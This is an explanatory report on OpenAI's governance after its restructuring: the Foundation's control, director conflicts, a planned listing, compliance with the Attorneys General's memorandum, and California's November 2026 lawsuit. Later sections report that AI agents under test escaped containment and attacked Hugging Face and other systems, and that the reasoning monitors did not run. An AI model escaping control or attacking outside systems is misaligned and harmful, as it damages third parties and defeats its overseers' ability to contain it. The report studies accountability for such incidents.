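Most of the strong terms depend on the Foundation being willing to use its powers against the company, and many critics doubt that it would. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. In LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, a report by the news organisation CalMatters, Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, who belongs to EyesOnOpenAI, complained of "a bazillion conflicts of interest". Orson Aguilar, who also belongs to EyesOnOpenAI, said the nonprofit was still under the influence of the business it was supposed to oversee.

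The criticism has a solid basis. By September 2026 the Foundation had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo, a member of the Safety and Security Committee, runs Quora, a major OpenAI customer. In the Musk trial, Taylor testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization", though the Foundation's committee can halt a release.

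Not for Private Gain agrees that the overlap is a problem but gives more weight to the legal duties. In a November 2025 statement, it argued that OpenAI cannot disregard the terms "without risking legal action by the Attorneys General". Whitmer calls the terms "additional hooks" that the states would not have over an ordinary PBC. If the committee approved a dangerous model for commercial reasons, or the Foundation kept company directors who were undermining the mission, the Attorneys General could sue the Foundation's directors for breach of fiduciary duty. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, told Obsolete that this duty partly made up for the overlap.

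Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told CalMatters that the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the safety committee, but that much would depend on its members and their relationship to OpenAI.

The Attorneys General knew about the problem, which is presumably why they required a second separate director and annual training on the directors' duties. Bonta said he would be "keeping a close eye on OpenAI". Jennings also promised to keep watching, and told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". OpenAI says that the nonprofit has always governed and controlled the business, and that under the new structure the mission and commercial success "advance together". It did not answer CalMatters' questions about how it would keep the Foundation independent.

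Weissman's claim has become harder to defend since Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested delays to two model releases. The requests show that the committee can slow the company down, but not that the Foundation would replace directors or go to court in a serious dispute. Nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sit on the company's board, so the Attorneys General are the more credible enforcers. But they have to learn of a problem first, and they depend on OpenAI for much of their information.

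### What would a stock market listing change?

OpenAI had filed initial paperwork for a listing by July 2026, according to Aguilar and Bracy. In September, Altman ruled out a listing that year, citing AI safety (Revell, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*, 2026). By 1 December, the company was aiming to list in the first half of 2027 and was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

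The Foundation's control rests on the Class N stock, so a listing would not by itself end that control. Aguilar and Bracy point out that the Foundation could sell its entire 26 percent stake and still choose the directors. But banks and new investors might ask for changes to the charter before they bought shares. The Foundation's approval rights and the 21-day notice rule would cover the most serious changes. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive a listing.

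Going public could make some terms easier to enforce, because US securities rules generally require companies to describe their governance and file important contracts. Investors might then see the contract behind the committee's approval right. Aguilar and Bracy's coalition has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI fully discloses its governance risks.

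A stock market listing would also let more shareholders sue. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a listed PBC can sue over the balancing duty if they hold at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 2 percent would be $25 billion, so the $2 million threshold would let many smaller investors sue, including some who care about the mission. A listing would also give directors a daily share price to worry about, and halting a major release could cut the company's market value by billions of dollars within hours.

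Giving up the Class N stock would do much more damage than a listing. Without the stock, the Foundation could no longer veto a change to the charter's safety rule or replace directors who ignored it. The memorandum and the contracts on the safety committee and on free resources would not automatically end, but the Foundation would lose its main means of making the company comply.

The Foundation's directors would still owe a duty to the mission under paragraph 5 when deciding whether to give up the stock. The nonprofit-law scholar Rose Chan Loui describes a charity's purpose as a binding commitment to the public, which the law makes hard to abandon. If the board gave away control or sold it cheaply, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop the deal. A high price would make his case harder, because the directors could argue that the money would do more for the mission than control would.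 OpenAI's first plan raised the same question in 2024, but the Attorneys General dealt with it through negotiation, so their successors would have no court ruling from that dispute to rely on.

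## Has OpenAI kept the terms, and how has the Attorney General responded?

By early December 2026, OpenAI had kept most of the terms that outsiders can check. It remained in San Francisco, the Foundation still held its Class N stock, and a second director had joined the Foundation's board without joining the company's. However, OpenAI does not appear to have published the annual report that paragraph 17 requires. Many of the other terms concern private meetings, unpublished contracts or directors' reasoning, so the public cannot tell whether it has kept them. In November, Bonta sued OpenAI over how it tests its models, but under consumer and nuisance law rather than for breach of the memorandum.

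### What outsiders can confirm

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) rated OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments. The reviewers are advocates who opposed the restructuring, and they relied on public information, without access to OpenAI's internal records or what it had told the two states. Their ratings are therefore a good guide to the public evidence but do not prove any breach.

| Rating in September 2026 | Commitments | Basis |
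|---|---|---|
| Compliant (5) | Headquarters (¶1), Class N control (¶2), shared mission (¶3), publishing the OpenAI Charter (¶4), the committee's power to halt releases (¶11) | Public information, including court testimony |
| Presumed compliant (8) | Directors' duties (¶5), charitable assets in California (¶6), approval rights (¶7), the committee's contract (¶9), its chair's observer rights (¶10), meetings with the state (¶18), notice of major changes (¶19), training (¶21) | No public sign of a breach |
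| Partially compliant (1) | Protecting teenagers and others (¶12) | New safeguards, but also lawsuits calling them inadequate |
| Uncertain (1) | Conflict policies and independent committees (¶16) | OpenAI has not confirmed who sits on the committees |
| Potentially noncompliant (3) | Mission-only rule on safety (¶8), free staff and resources (¶13), independent directors (¶15) | Safety incidents, no known oversight staff, directors' business ties |
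| To be determined (2) | Second separate director (¶14), annual report (¶17) | Still outstanding at the time |

Two of the "potentially noncompliant" ratings look harsh. OpenAI put the mission-only rule in the company's charter, as it agreed to do in paragraph 8. Safety incidents suggest that the company managed its tests badly, but they don't show that a director put profit ahead of the mission. OpenAI has probably also kept to the wording of paragraph 15, even if a majority of the company's directors have commercial ties. Altman is the only director who works for the company, and its board decides whether the others count as independent.

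The evidence on protecting teenagers is also less clear than it looks. Boone (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that by November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged harm to children and adults. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT. Paragraph 12 requires only that OpenAI continue to take measures, so those states could win without showing that it broke the memorandum.

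### A second separate director

On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline in paragraph 14, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board but not the company's. Not For Private Gain had not taken his appointment into account.

The parties wrote that a "current" director would serve only on the Foundation's board. "Current" probably means anyone who is a director when the deadline arrives, though a strict reader could take it to mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, which Christiano was not.

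Even OpenAI's critics accept that the appointment was enough. In the *OpenAI Report Card*, published in October 2026, advocates who had written to Bonta in May concluded that OpenAI had "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". They complained that it had acted at the last minute, though it still had seven weeks left. They also suspected a public relations move, but OpenAI's motive doesn't affect compliance. Their stronger point is that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

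### How well does the Foundation oversee safety?

Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* about the two delayed releases is still the best evidence that oversight works. Kolter added that the committee had caused delays many other times by asking for more information before its final review, and that the company had not resisted.

However, Not For Private Gain could not establish when or why the committee asked for the two delays. The committee existed before the memorandum, so it may have made one or both requests before OpenAI signed it.

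The committee's part-time members also need staff. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain listed five indicators to watch over the next year, including whether OpenAI gave the nonprofit enough staff and resources for oversight. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the recapitalization. The people it has announced mostly run grant programmes. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, for example, leads its work on AI resilience. As of September, the Foundation had no chief executive and no publicly known staff for overseeing the company.

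The Foundation may be more to blame for this than the company. Under paragraph 13, the Foundation's board decides what staff it reasonably needs, so if the board never asked for staff to oversee the company, the company has not broken its promise. The board would then have to explain how it could do its job without them.

Board chair Bret Taylor's description of the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" suggests the board may not have seen the need. He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, which is not its job under the memorandum. That context makes the remark less damaging than it sounds on its own, but it was still a poor description for the chair to give.

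Directors' business interests raise further doubts. In July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards. Each runs a company that is a large enough customer for OpenAI to profile on its website. The *OpenAI Report Card* also points to OpenAI's $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip maker in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Adam D'Angelo own shares. Altman's stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion in total.

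A personal stake doesn't prove a deal was bad for OpenAI, and a director can stay out of the decision. But OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, so outsiders can't judge how well the policy handles such cases. D'Angelo's stake in Cerebras matters most for safety, because D'Angelo sits on the Safety and Security Committee and Cerebras benefits when OpenAI needs more computing power.

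### The committee and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it discovered its role only after hearing about the attack from Hugging Face.

OpenAI has not said whether the committee took part in any decisions that led to the attack, or whether anyone had told it about earlier containment failures. Staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". After the incident, OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. Not For Private Gain thinks this is the right role for the committee but doubts it has the resources for it.

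Either the committee knew about the earlier failures and misjudged the danger by letting testing continue, or the company didn't tell it about the kind of problem it was supposed to watch. Halting a release would not have helped, because these were internal tests, but the committee oversaw model development and so had good reason to ask about them.

The incident also drew attention to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. OpenAI had committed to reviewing the policy at least once a year but had not updated it since April 2025, so it did not reflect the committee's power under the memorandum to halt a release.

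In May 2026, OpenAI published a narrower policy to comply with SB 53, California's law on the safety of advanced AI, and with European rules. OpenAI can face penalties under SB 53 for breaking this policy, but it mostly covers models released to the public, while the older policy also covers models that OpenAI uses internally. In August, OpenAI said it would update the older policy, add safeguards and slow its training in the meantime.

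### The missing annual report

More than 13 months after the recapitalization, OpenAI does not appear to have published its first report on progress towards the mission. The parties set no date for the report, but the most natural reading is that it was due by late October 2026, a year after the recapitalization. OpenAI could argue that it has until the end of 2026, or that it needs time after a full year to write the report.

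The delay matters because the report could help critics answer many questions they currently cannot. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain in the report what counts as a "safety and security" decision, when the committee had stepped in and how it had learned of incidents. The group also wanted figures for the committee's staff and funding, so that the public could follow them from year to year.

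A new tax filing covers some of the Foundation's finances but does not replace the report. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times article on the filing. At the end of 2025, the Foundation held about $140.2 billion of equity in the company and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares, presumably through the warrant. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, but most of that year came before the recapitalization.

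In March 2026, the Foundation said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Not For Private Gain called this slow because it is less than 1 percent of the Foundation's stake, while US law requires private foundations to pay out about 5 percent. That rule does not apply to the Foundation, which isn't a private foundation. The memorandum sets no spending target, so low spending does not break the agreement, though it may be a poor use of charitable assets.

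### Did OpenAI remove safety from its mission?

The *OpenAI Report Card* also charges that OpenAI dropped safety from the nonprofit's mission during the restructuring. If OpenAI had changed the mission itself, it might have broken paragraph 3, under which the recapitalization was to leave the mission unchanged.

The charge rests on the wording of the nonprofit's tax forms, which Gioino (2026) compared for Fortune in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. For 2022 and 2023, the nonprofit described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". On the 2024 form, which came out in November 2025, it wrote only that its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, removing the references to safety and financial return.

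But a charity's tax form does not set its legal purpose. The nonprofit's purpose has had the shorter wording since 2020, five years before the recapitalization, and the OpenAI Foundation uses the same words on its website. The new tax form made the description match that purpose. The critics are right that the form's wording changed, but this doesn't show that OpenAI changed the mission that paragraph 3 protects.

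Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, makes the stronger argument that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety when safety is in neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's. The safety rule in the company's charter only partly addresses this problem, because a director could still defend a quick release as good for humanity.

The advocates also say OpenAI has closed four safety teams since the restructuring, but they say the closures spanned roughly two years, so some came before the memorandum.

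### From the coalition's request to a subpoena

In May 2026, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked Bonta to revisit the deal and assess whether the Foundation's structure and its compliance with the memorandum protected sufficiently against conflicts of interest. Teri Olle, whose organisation belongs to the coalition, said in the Economic Security Project press release that until Bonta intervened, the matter would remain "a potential liability for all current and future OpenAI investors".

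Bonta does not appear to have reopened the recapitalization. He would have difficulty using the coalition's complaint about Cerebras to do so, because OpenAI signed the Cerebras contract about two months after the memorandum. OpenAI could have withheld the deal from him only if it was already negotiating with Cerebras in October 2025.

He responded more forcefully to the Hugging Face incident. His office announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, on 30 September. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of an investigation into incidents caused by OpenAI's operations and models.

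Attorney General Bonta was not satisfied with what he received. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident it knew about. It also alleges that OpenAI sent him mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

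If he is right, OpenAI may also have fallen short of paragraph 18, which requires it to give his office timely information about its operations. Not For Private Gain had presumed that OpenAI was keeping this term. OpenAI could reply that paragraph 18 concerns regular meetings and does not determine how much it must hand over under a subpoena.

### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 16 November, Bonta sued the Foundation and the company in San Francisco Superior Court under California's Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code § 17200 onwards) and its public nuisance law (Civil Code § 3494). He can win under either law without proving a breach of the memorandum.

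The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, but used a flawed test environment and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that he also accuses OpenAI of failing to do the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework. A company can usually change a voluntary safety policy at will, but it may break the law if it misleads the public about following one.

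Bonta wants the $2,500 penalties from each defendant, and the total depends on what a judge counts as a violation. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if the judge counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, or about $44 million if the judge counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack. Even the larger sum would be small for OpenAI. The Foundation would have to pay its penalties from charitable assets, which Bonta has a duty to protect.

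The nuisance claim does not require proof that OpenAI deceived anyone. A public nuisance is a condition that harms a considerable number of people or interferes with their use of property, such as smoke from a factory. Officials can ask a court to order it "abated", or removed. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court largely upheld a ruling that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for homes when they knew it was dangerous. This may be one reason Bonta stresses that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous.

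He will still have to persuade a judge that experiments inside one company threaten the public. He argues that they endanger anything connected to the internet, and he alleges attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases that store health information. But part of his case concerns the risk of future attacks, which will be harder to prove than harm from pollution or lead paint.

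The request for court orders is probably the most important part of the suit. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices, remove the danger and give up any profits from the conduct. An order could directly cover training and internal testing, which the memorandum leaves largely to the committee. Bonta said at a press conference that tools like OpenAI's have "enormous potential" but "must be developed and designed safely" (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

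OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the incident OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. He added that the company would keep working with Bonta's office.

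He has a point about other companies. Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, although it considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that testing organisations such as METR have told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests. But Bonta is also suing over OpenAI's own choices and public assurances. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".
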